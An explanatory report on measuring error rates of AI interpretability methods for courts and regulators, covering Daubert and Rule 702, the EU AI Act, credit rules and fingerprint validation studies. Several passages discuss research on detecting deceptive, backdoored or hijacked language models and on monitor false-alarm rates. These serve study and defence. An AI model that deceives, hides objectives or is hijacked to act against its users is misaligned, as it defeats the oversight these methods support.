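# Validating AI interpretability methods for courts and regulators: ground truth, error rates and comparison with other expert methods

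## Interpretability claims and what an error rate means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because developers build neural networks by designing a training procedure, which sets billions of numerical weights that no person wrote or can read like a program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

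An interpretability method produces claims about a model's internal workings or the causes of its output. A bank might use one to explain why its model rejected a loan application, or a developer might use one to argue that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour. If such a claim reaches a court or a regulator, somebody should ask how often the method gets such claims wrong. The error rate is one of the Daubert factors that US federal judges weigh before they admit expert evidence. It depends on the type of claim, because different types fail in different ways.

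### Four kinds of claim

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, so its explanation holds only near that input. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to calculate each feature's contribution across combinations of features. Saliency maps, which are common for images, use gradients to measure how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

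An attribution is wrong when its score differs from the feature's real contribution, but "real" is ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the process that generated the data (whether income determines who repays) from the model's behaviour (whether income affected this decision). An applicant who suspects discrimination needs the answer about the model. If the model relied on her postcode, an explanation that names her income is false, even if income would have been a sensible ground for refusal.

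**What information is present.** Analysts can record a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require analysts to choose a property in advance. It breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and a person or another language model then labels each feature.

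A claim that a model represents a property P is wrong if the label does not fit, or if the property was never there and a complicated probe constructed it from noise. People also read too much into these findings. A probe that recovers an applicant's sex from the activations shows that the information is available, but the model may have ignored it when making the decision. Barez and colleagues therefore count "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing cannot support.

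A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the analyst, carries out a particular behaviour. To test this, researchers disable the circuit by overwriting its activations with reference values and measure how much of the behaviour disappears (necessity). They then disable everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains (sufficiency). The claim is plainly wrong if the behaviour continues without the circuit, or if the circuit alone cannot produce it. Most results fall between these extremes. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A circuit that explains 70% can be judged right or wrong only after someone sets a cut-off.

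In an audit, the analyst looks for a hidden fault in a model, which may be a backdoor, a concealed objective or a tendency to deceive. The analyst then concludes whether the model, or one of its conversations, shows the fault. An error is either flagging a clean case or passing a faulty one. Barez and colleagues describe how false alarms arise in model diffing, a technique for finding what changed when a developer retrained a model. The tool can list a feature as new when the model already represented it and retraining only rotated its direction.

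### From a narrative to something one can count

An audit verdict is a yes or a no, so evaluators can run the method on many cases whose true state they know and count the mistakes. To count mistakes in a narrative explanation ("this part of the network keeps track of years"), someone must first decide which observations would contradict it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to treat such descriptions as hypotheses, and criticize the field for regularly confusing them with conclusions.

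*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn an interpretability claim into one with a measurable error rate. Earlier researchers had used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a now very old language model. Huang and colleagues read each description as a prediction that the neuron fires on every string that fits it and on no others. If the description is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron should fire on "2001" but not on "pizza". They tested 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best-scoring descriptions. The neurons fired 64% of the time when their descriptions predicted they would, and the descriptions accounted for only half of the occasions on which the neurons fired. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role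 the descriptions suggested.

These descriptions earned top scores on a test that used ten passages of text, the five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description reads "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is false, but five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the score stays close to perfect. The measured error rate was low because the test rarely included cases that could reveal an error. Better models do not fix this problem, and a single accuracy figure quoted by a developer may hide it.

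### The arithmetic

Once the claim is a yes or a no and the truth is available, every result falls into one of four boxes.

| | Fault present | Fault absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Method flags a fault** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Method flags nothing** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
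| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of clean cases that the method flags |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | share of faulty cases that the method flags |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flags that are true |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | sensitivity / false positive rate | how much more often a flag occurs in faulty cases than in clean ones |

In its 2016 report on forensic science, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) held that nobody can judge the weight of a forensic match without knowing both the false positive rate and the sensitivity. It also cautioned that "error" suggests fault in a courtroom but not in statistics. A wrong answer that arises by chance counts as an error even if the analyst applied the method perfectly.

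The probability that a given flag is true, called the positive predictive value, depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the fault is among the cases examined. A judge therefore can't work it out from a method's sensitivity and false positive rate alone. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and is used on 100,000 cases. If 1 case in 1,000 has the fault, the method flags 90 of the 100 faulty cases and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 8% of its 1,089 flags are true. If 1 case in 10 has the fault, the same method produces 9,000 true flags and 900 false ones, so about 91% of its flags are true.

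The likelihood ratio is a more compact way to express this, since the odds of a fault after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. In the example, the ratio of 90 raises the odds from 1 to 999 to roughly 1 to 11. For nine flags in ten to be true at that base rate, with sensitivity unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. The ratio is useful to courts because an expert can report it without estimating how probable the fault was beforehand. The court still needs that estimate, and for a single disputed model there may be no natural population from which to take a base rate.

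Interpreting a clean result takes the same care. The method in the example passes 98,911 cases, of which 10 are faulty, or about 1 in 9,900. That is very reassuring, but mostly because only 1 case in 1,000 was faulty to begin with.

False alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the fault isn't very rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's unethical actions, gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, used where 8 in 100 queries are malicious. The detector catches about 7 of the 8 and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 92.

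Research papers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of any of these figures. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it summarizes performance over every possible threshold, it doesn't show the false positive rate at the threshold in use. It also stays the same however rare the fault is.

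Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in logs of the agents' tool calls. These are not interpretability methods, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions and a threshold fixed beforehand on training data, only 7.6% of its alerts were true, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. That implies a likelihood ratio of around 4. Changing only the proportion of difficult cases among the clean sessions moved the share of true alerts anywhere from 3.9% to 11.7%. A false positive rate therefore describes a method's performance on a particular population of clean cases, and may not hold for another.

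Work on deception has a similar gap. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares ways of detecting lies from a model's activations, uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves false positive rates at strict thresholds to later research. That is reasonable for a study of how models represent lies, but it gives a court little to use. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also reports sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1%, which can matter more than AUROC where false alarms do serious harm. This figure still depends on setting the threshold correctly. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated a deception probe whose developers had reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at the same false positive rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the sensitivity was 73.2%.

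### Validity and repeatability

Validity concerns whether a finding is right, and repeatability concerns whether two analysts, or one analyst on two occasions, reach the same finding. PCAST uses "reproducible" when different examiners agree and "repeatable" when the same examiner reaches the same result again, and it requires both in addition to accuracy. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) makes the same distinction between validity and repeatability for neuron labels. A label is faithful if it captures what the neuron does, and stable if it stays the same when the analyst switches to another set of test inputs.

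Analysts can agree perfectly on a false finding. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a neuron that drives this choice. In the toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. Two analysts working from that data could both label the neuron "doctor" every time and conclude that the model infers sex from profession. But "male" fits the data equally well, and under that label the neuron is no evidence of bias. Deciding between the labels requires inputs where only one applies, such as a man who is not a doctor.

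Disagreement between analysts is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum error rate. If two analysts give opposite answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so a pair who disagree in 20% of cases must have an average error rate of at least 10%. When repeatability is good, the error rate can still be high, because analysts who agree can both be wrong.

### Where the right answer comes from

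All of these measures require ground truth, a correct answer that somebody knows independently of the method. The organisers of a fingerprint study know the source of each print because they can collect the prints themselves. For an ordinarily trained model, usually nobody knows the true mechanism, which is why people need the method. Researchers have found three ways to work around this problem, and each has drawbacks.

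Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose mechanism they know because they designed it. Sharkey and colleagues describe networks whose weights researchers write by hand or produce by compiling a short program. Such networks are small and artificial, and a method that succeeds on them may fail on a commercial model.

Researchers can plant a fault in an otherwise realistic model and see who finds it, but the label for that fault can be doubtful. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to repeat the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other groups had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Proving what a model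 believes is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only certify lies that are detectable in some setting, and those are presumably the easier ones to detect.

Another option is to test predictions instead of the mechanism. *Pando* (2026) scores interpretability methods by how much they improve forecasts of a model's behaviour on new inputs, compared with forecasts made without access to the model's internals. Its test models follow a known decision tree, but in principle anyone can check forecasts for any model, because behaviour is observable. However, a wrong account of the mechanism can still predict well. An account in which the model responds to "doctor" and one in which it responds to "male" give the same forecasts until a test case includes one attribute without the other.

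The reference labels used to measure an error rate may also be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a model trained to explain features inside language models. A second model graded its explanations against reference labels, which a language model had also written. The researchers reviewed 100 explanations that had been graded zero. Only 27% were straightforward errors by the explaining model, and another 18% concerned features that activate too rarely to characterise. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5% and grader mistakes for 11%, so more than half of the apparent errors came from the labels or the grader. Because the researchers checked only explanations graded zero, their review does not show how many wrong explanations the grader had passed.

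## What courts and regulators ask for now

In US federal courts, a judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. The same rule would govern an interpretability researcher's testimony about the inside of a model. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual for federal judges, traces how the test for admitting experts developed.

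From 1923 many courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a case about the polygraph, and admitted a scientific technique if scientists in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), families claimed that an anti-nausea drug taken in pregnancy had caused birth defects. The trial judge had excluded their experts under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test, and that judges must decide for themselves whether a method is more likely than not reliable. It gave them five factors to consider:

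1. whether anyone has tested the technique, or could
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication
3. its "known or potential rate of error"
4. whether standards control how people use it
5. how widely scientists in the field accept it

None of the five Daubert factors is decisive, and the Supreme Court set no maximum error rate, so a judge may admit a method that errs fairly often or one whose error rate nobody has measured. SHAP, for example, would do well on publication and probably on general acceptance, since thousands of people use it, but neither factor shows how often it is wrong about a particular kind of model.

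When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court still rejected the families' experts. They had done their research for the lawsuit, nobody had reviewed it, and they had not checked their method against any objective source. That left the court with only their qualifications, conclusions and "assurances of reliability". An interpretability expert can't entirely avoid doing research for the lawsuit, because somebody has to analyse the disputed model. But in injury cases, according to the manual, courts like to see independent research on whether a drug can cause the harm and don't expect it on whether the drug harmed this plaintiff. For interpretability, the counterpart would be independent research on how often the method errs, done before anyone sued.

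*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) matters as much as *Daubert* for this kind of evidence. In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. An expert leaves such a gap by finding an applicant's sex in a model's activations and concluding from that alone that the model discriminated. The Court also held that appeals courts may overturn rulings on whether to admit expert testimony only for abuse of discretion, so two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same method and both rulings could stand.

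*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony beyond scientists to engineers and other technical experts. The expert had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court considered whether this inspection could support a conclusion about this tyre, not whether such inspections are reasonable in general. By the same reasoning, an interpretability method's error rate on small image classifiers would be weak support for a claim about a bank's credit model.

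### The 2023 amendment

Many courts kept admitting doubtful experts and leaving the jury to decide how much weight they deserved. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, gives this as a reason for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The rule now explicitly requires the side offering the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

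The amendment also requires judges to check that experts do not claim more than their method can support. The committee's note advises judges assessing forensic experts, such as fingerprint examiners, to obtain an error rate estimate where possible from studies of the method's accuracy. This is the closest the federal rules come to an error-rate requirement. The note is not binding, and its advice is about forensic experts, but the committee was worried about methods that depend on the examiner's judgement. Labelling a neuron or choosing the boundary of a circuit also depends on judgement.

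Judges have added other factors, and the National Academies' list of them includes whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. An analyst who labels a neuron "doctor" when "male" fits the data equally well would fail on that point, even if many colleagues chose the same label.

### Output as evidence, and an interpretation as evidence

Discussions of AI in court often fail to distinguish an AI system's output from an explanation of that output. If a prosecutor offers a match from a facial recognition system, the dispute is over whether the match is correct, and the relevant error rate is how often the system matches the wrong person. Suppose instead that a rejected applicant sues a bank, and her expert uses SHAP to testify that the bank's model turned her down because of her postcode. She argues that the model's decision was wrong, so her case does not depend on the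 model being accurate. It depends on the explanation, and the relevant error rate is how often SHAP attributes a decision to a feature that the model did not rely on.

The error rate of a model's predictions is independent of the error rate of experts' accounts of the model. An expert can be right or wrong about how a model works however well it predicts, so a bank that proves its model predicts defaults accurately has not shown that the applicant's expert is wrong about how the model works.

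Rule 702 already covers the applicant's expert, because she is a witness giving a technical opinion. Furman confirms that the rule also covers any AI tool that a testifying expert relies on. It is uncertain whether the rule covers AI output presented without an expert, perhaps by an employee who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

Evidence from an interpretability tool can reach a court with or without an expert to explain it. If a company's monitoring software uses a deception probe to flag a conversation and a technician gives the log to the court, the flag is AI output without an expert. If a researcher testifies about what the probe measures, that is expert testimony. Some expert opinions would combine the two. For example, when a language model has labelled a sparse autoencoder's features, an expert who relies on those labels has to defend both the autoencoder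 and the labelling model.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee drafted Rule 707 to cover AI output offered without an expert witness. The output would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. According to the law firm Proskauer's chronology, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

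The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in the papers for its May meeting that, of the 59 comments that addressed the rule, 3 supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the phrase "machine-generated evidence" because it seemed to cover almost everything. The American Association for Justice worried about the rule's effect on surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit. Others expected the cost of technical experts to favour the richer side. Several opponents believed that the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit, which the committee's reporter called a misconception.

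In May 2026 the committee produced a narrower draft of Rule 707. It covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. On 7 May the committee decided not to publish the draft until it had heard from technical specialists, and in June the Standing Committee above it also took no action. The specialists appeared on 15 October and struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

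The draft is still useful because it shows how experienced judges and lawyers would weigh explanation against testing. Under their draft note, which Furman reproduces, a court should usually find that a system's reliability has not been shown if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The side offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, "for example through validation studies", that it has a low rate of error. The committee gave no figure for "low", but it told judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the opposing side can get access to it.

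So testing can make up for a missing explanation. The committee did not discuss what happens when a party supplies an untested explanation. A party could present a SHAP plot to explain how its black-box system works, and the judge would then not know how reliable either the system's output or the plot is.

Legal scholars disagree about which of the two matters more, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules collected extracts from both sides. In a 2024 article, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that an expert should trace how the system reached its specific conclusion. In their view, *Daubert* forbids accepting a neural network's answer without such an explanation, and the explanation must have "fidelity", meaning that it reasonably represents what the system did. They cite an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was responding to a copyright tag in the corner of the horse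 pictures. The classifier would have scored well on a test that used more pictures from the same collection.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney (2025) think independent testing could be enough. They borrow a comparison from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a textbook on AI. Given a choice between an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, and one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation, most people would board the second.

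The comparison with test-flying an aircraft seems broadly sound for AI output, provided the test conditions resemble those of actual use. The horse classifier shows what happens when they don't. But the comparison helps little with an interpretability claim, where the explanation itself is being tested. Anyone can see whether an aircraft lands, but to check an explanation's fidelity, a tester needs to know what the system really did, which is again the problem of ground truth. Jurs and DeVito identify the right property, but a court would still need a way to measure how often a method's explanations have it.

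### Rulings on experts who relied on tools

There is no known reported ruling on whether SHAP, LIME or a similar method is reliable enough for court. The closest decisions concern experts who relied on software they could not defend.

In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert who had used two commercial tools to value patents. He couldn't explain how the first tool scored each patent's importance, and the judge wrote that its conclusion was "impossible to test" if the expert had no understanding of how it worked. He understood the second tool, but he had given equal weight to all of its inputs, including the number of inventors, without any reason to think that they tracked a patent's value. The ruling on the second tool is more instructive for interpretability. An expert who can state the formula for SHAP would meet the first objection, but she would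 still have to show that a high score means the model relied on the feature in the way she claims.

The decision in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York state court case, depended partly on repeatability. An expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and could not remember what he had typed. The judge asked Copilot the same question several times and got a different figure each time. LIME's explanations can also vary between runs, because it changes the input at random. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's limits, as well as its use for "fairwashing", in which a developer produces a respectable explanation for an unfair model. An expert who ran LIME once without recording the settings would face similar questions to the expert in *Weber*.

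Courts have been more lenient when the expert's opinion depended little on the AI tool. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer had finished his report on an allegedly defective splitting maul before he asked ChatGPT to confirm it. The court saw "little risk" to his method and let him testify. Interpretability evidence might be admitted most easily in the same way, as support for stronger evidence. If an expert has resubmitted an application with only the postcode changed and the decision flipped, a SHAP plot that also points to the postcode adds a little support, but the case doesn't depend on it.

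Statistical software offers a more optimistic precedent. Riper and Shah (2025), in *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony*, point out that US courts were once wary of packages such as Stata and now rarely question them. In *McReynolds v. Sodexho* (2004), a judge accepted a regression from an expert who had not written the code, because the expert understood the method. Riper and Shah credit this acceptance to known error rates, transparent programming and peer review, and expect AI tools to gain acceptance in the same way.

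For models built from decision trees, software can compute SHAP values exactly, so the calculation itself introduces no error. But that does not settle what the values mean. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that SHAP reflects correlation, not cause, and that developers can manipulate it. Courts and regulators usually want the cause. *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh's introduction to the method for US insurance regulators, begins with the dictionary definition of explaining, which is to give "the reason for or cause of" something. Lawyers have had decades to learn that a regression coefficient can be correct without showing cause, but they have had much less practice with SHAP.

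Opposing parties may soon be able to see more of how experts reach their results. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's AI prompts because they were part of her methodology. The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it. If this reasoning prevails, it would probably also apply to the settings of an attribution method and to the runs an analyst tried and discarded.

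### The EU AI Act

Regulators mostly act before any dispute, by requiring documents and design features. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on providers, who develop "high-risk" AI systems such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and on deployers, who use them. Several of the Act's provisions concern explanation.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Point 2(b) includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. A provider can write most of this from its own development records, without using an interpretability method. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the measures needed for human oversight, including technical measures "to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by deployers. An interpretability method such as SHAP or a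 probe could count as such a measure, but the text does not require the provider to test whether the chosen method gives correct answers.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The word "correctly" may matter, because a lawyer could argue that a tool which regularly misleads its users does not enable correct interpretation, and that a provider must therefore know how often the tool misleads them. This reading is possible but not established.

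Article 86 gives people seriously disadvantaged by a high-risk system's output the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These explanations concern one case, whereas Annex IV concerns the system as a whole. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect of explanations under the EU's data protection law, similarly distinguishes global SHAP, which addresses how a model works, from local SHAP, which addresses why it reached a particular decision. A method validated for one purpose may fail at the other. Article 86 also leaves room for an explanation that uses no interpretability method, such as a statement that the system gave a low score and the loan officer followed it.

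The EU AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate their systems' predictions are (Article 15) and to include those figures in the instructions for use (Article 13). No provision requires an error rate for explanations of those predictions.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed Articles 13 and 14 and the documentation duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before then. The delay allows time to write harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have fallen well behind schedule in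 writing them, which was a main reason for the postponement. If the EU ever adopts a test for interpretation tools, it would fit best in those standards.

### Credit refusals, bank models and frontier audits

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons if the applicant asks for them. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so a plausible but inaccurate explanation does not comply.

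The same commentary shows how hard it is to say what "true" means. For credit scores, it allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant has high debts and a short credit history. If people who only just pass also tend to have high debts, the first comparison may single out her credit history while the second singles out her debts. Both notices would comply, so anyone measuring an error rate for such reasons would first have to specify the comparison.

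In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these duties to complex algorithms. It warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. Of the official texts discussed here, the circular comes closest to requiring a validated explanation, but it is guidance and does not describe a test or set a pass mark.

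Bank supervisors know far more about validating models than about validating explanations. Under model risk guidance that US agencies revised in April 2026, supervisors expect banks to examine a model's design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. A bank that does this well will know how often its model is wrong about who defaults, but may still not know how often its stated reasons are wrong. The revised guidance also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the large language models that most recent interpretability research has focused on.

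Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If a developer cites interpretability findings as evidence that a model is safe, an auditor may be the first outsider with a formal reason to ask for the method's false positive rate and sensitivity.

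The table sets out which texts require an explanation, whether anyone has to validate it, and whether an error rate comes into it.

| Text | Explanation | Validation of the explanation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 and *Daubert* | The expert must be able to defend the method | Yes, when the explanation is the expert's evidence | One factor among several, with no maximum |
| Draft Rule 707 (not law) | Ordinarily, through an expert | Not addressed separately | A low one can make up for a missing explanation |
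| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV | Information and tools for interpreting outputs | No explicit duty | For the system's predictions only |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, to the affected person | No explicit duty | No |
| Regulation B | Yes, specific principal reasons | Reasons must be accurate; the 2022 circular expects validation | No |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Not the main concern | Validation concerns the model | For the model's predictions |

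## How other expert methods got their error rates

None of these rules and guidelines explains how to measure an expert method's error rate, so forensic scientists had to work that out themselves. Courts had relied on fingerprints for about a century before anyone ran a large test of examiners' accuracy. The tests that forensic scientists developed, and the arguments over them, are relevant to much of what an interpretability expert might tell a court.

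### The PCAST standard

The usual reference point is PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review of methods that compare a sample from a crime scene with one from a known source. PCAST says that a method has foundational validity if studies show that it gives accurate and consistent results, with measured error rates that suit the intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner in the case can use the method reliably and did so. A method with foundational validity can still lack validity as applied, for example because the print in the case is far more smudged than any in the studies.

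How researchers prove foundational validity depends on how much judgement the method involves. If the method is objective, as with analysis of DNA from a single person, they can check each step separately. A fingerprint examiner's steps are not defined precisely enough for that, so PCAST treats the examiner as a black box. In a black-box study, many examiners judge samples whose true sources only the organisers know, and the organisers count the mistakes.

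Many interpretability methods are partly objective and partly subjective. Researchers can check step by step how software computes a sparse autoencoder's features, but they can find out how often the features' labels are wrong only by testing them.

PCAST held that experience, training and professional certification cannot replace such tests. Some forensic scientists objected that doctors also rely on experience. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires their methods to be reliable. The Justice Department complained that PCAST had overlooked many studies. PCAST went through more than 400 papers that respondents had cited, and the department then said it had no further studies to suggest.

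A committee of fingerprint specialists objected that black-box studies could take money away from research into how examiners reach their decisions. PCAST agreed that this research was the better investment for methods that already had measured error rates. For other subjective methods, it said a discipline could stop offering testimony and develop an objective method instead. It would not accept testimony based on an untested method in the meantime.

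The addendum also says that the test problems in a study define the limits within which the method's reliability has support.

### Fingerprints

In 1984 the Justice Department called fingerprinting "infallible", and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. An FBI committee that reviewed the method's scientific basis recommended testing examiners.

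*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had one print like those found at crime scenes and one taken under controlled conditions. The prints in 224 pairs came from different fingers, and the researchers made these pairs difficult by searching a database of 58 million people for similar prints. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers (0.1%) and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six.

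PCAST calculated a higher false positive rate from the same data. It left out 455 comparisons that examiners had called inconclusive, because a jury usually hears only about conclusive ones. That left 6 errors in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604. PCAST also calculated the upper 95% confidence bound, roughly the highest true rate that fits the data reasonably well, which was 1 in 306. It recommends giving jurors this bound because it considers underestimating the error rate more dangerous than overestimating it.

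The bound matters most when a study is small or finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. One early pilot study had no false matches in 14 comparisons, after its author excluded an apparent clerical error. That result is compatible with an error rate as high as 19%. Likewise, if a company reports no false alarms on 14 clean models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 19%.

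Miami-Dade police ran the other study that PCAST accepted and found 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors. Excluding those would lower the rate to 0.7%, but PCAST refused to do so because it held that nobody should decide which errors count after seeing the results. That seems right, since a clerical error in a real case can also help convict someone.

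*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), the newest large replication, used lookalike prints from the FBI's newer and larger database. Some people had feared that a larger database would produce closer lookalikes and more false matches. The 156 examiners declared a false match in 0.2% of their responses to prints from different fingers, which is not clear evidence of an increase. One participant made most of those errors, and excluding that person would cut the rate by about half or more.

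The replication also shows why agreement between experts is hard to interpret. The Justice Department had suggested to PCAST that multiplying two examiners' error rates gives the chance that both make the same error. PCAST rejected this because a difficult print can mislead both examiners. In the 2025 study, no second examiner repeated a false match, but other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. Similarly, an expert who finds that SHAP and LIME agree should not multiply their error rates, at least until someone has measured how often they are wrong together.

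Knowing the expected answer can change what an expert sees. In a small experiment in 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had declared a match five years earlier. They led the examiners to believe these were the prints from the Mayfield error, and four of the five no longer declared a match. FBI scientists later found that in more than 90% of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked on the crime scene print after seeing the apparently matching one. PCAST therefore wants examiners to record their analysis of the crime scene print first. An interpretability analyst runs a similar risk if they know what a model is supposed to be hiding and can redraw the boundary of a circuit until it fits. Analysts can guard against this in a similar way, by writing down their predictions before they see the model's behaviour.

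The 2011 study had an "immediate and lasting impact in the courts", according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. The psychologists Quigley-McBride and Blackall argue in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) that courts and practitioners read too much into such studies. Examiners follow a common sequence of steps, but no rule sets how many matching features they need, so a measured error rate reflects an unknown mix of personal methods. Across the studies they reviewed, false positive rates ranged from under 1% to over 18%, and nobody knows how much of this variation comes from differences in procedure. The same criticism applies to circuit analysis if each analyst chooses a different cut-off.

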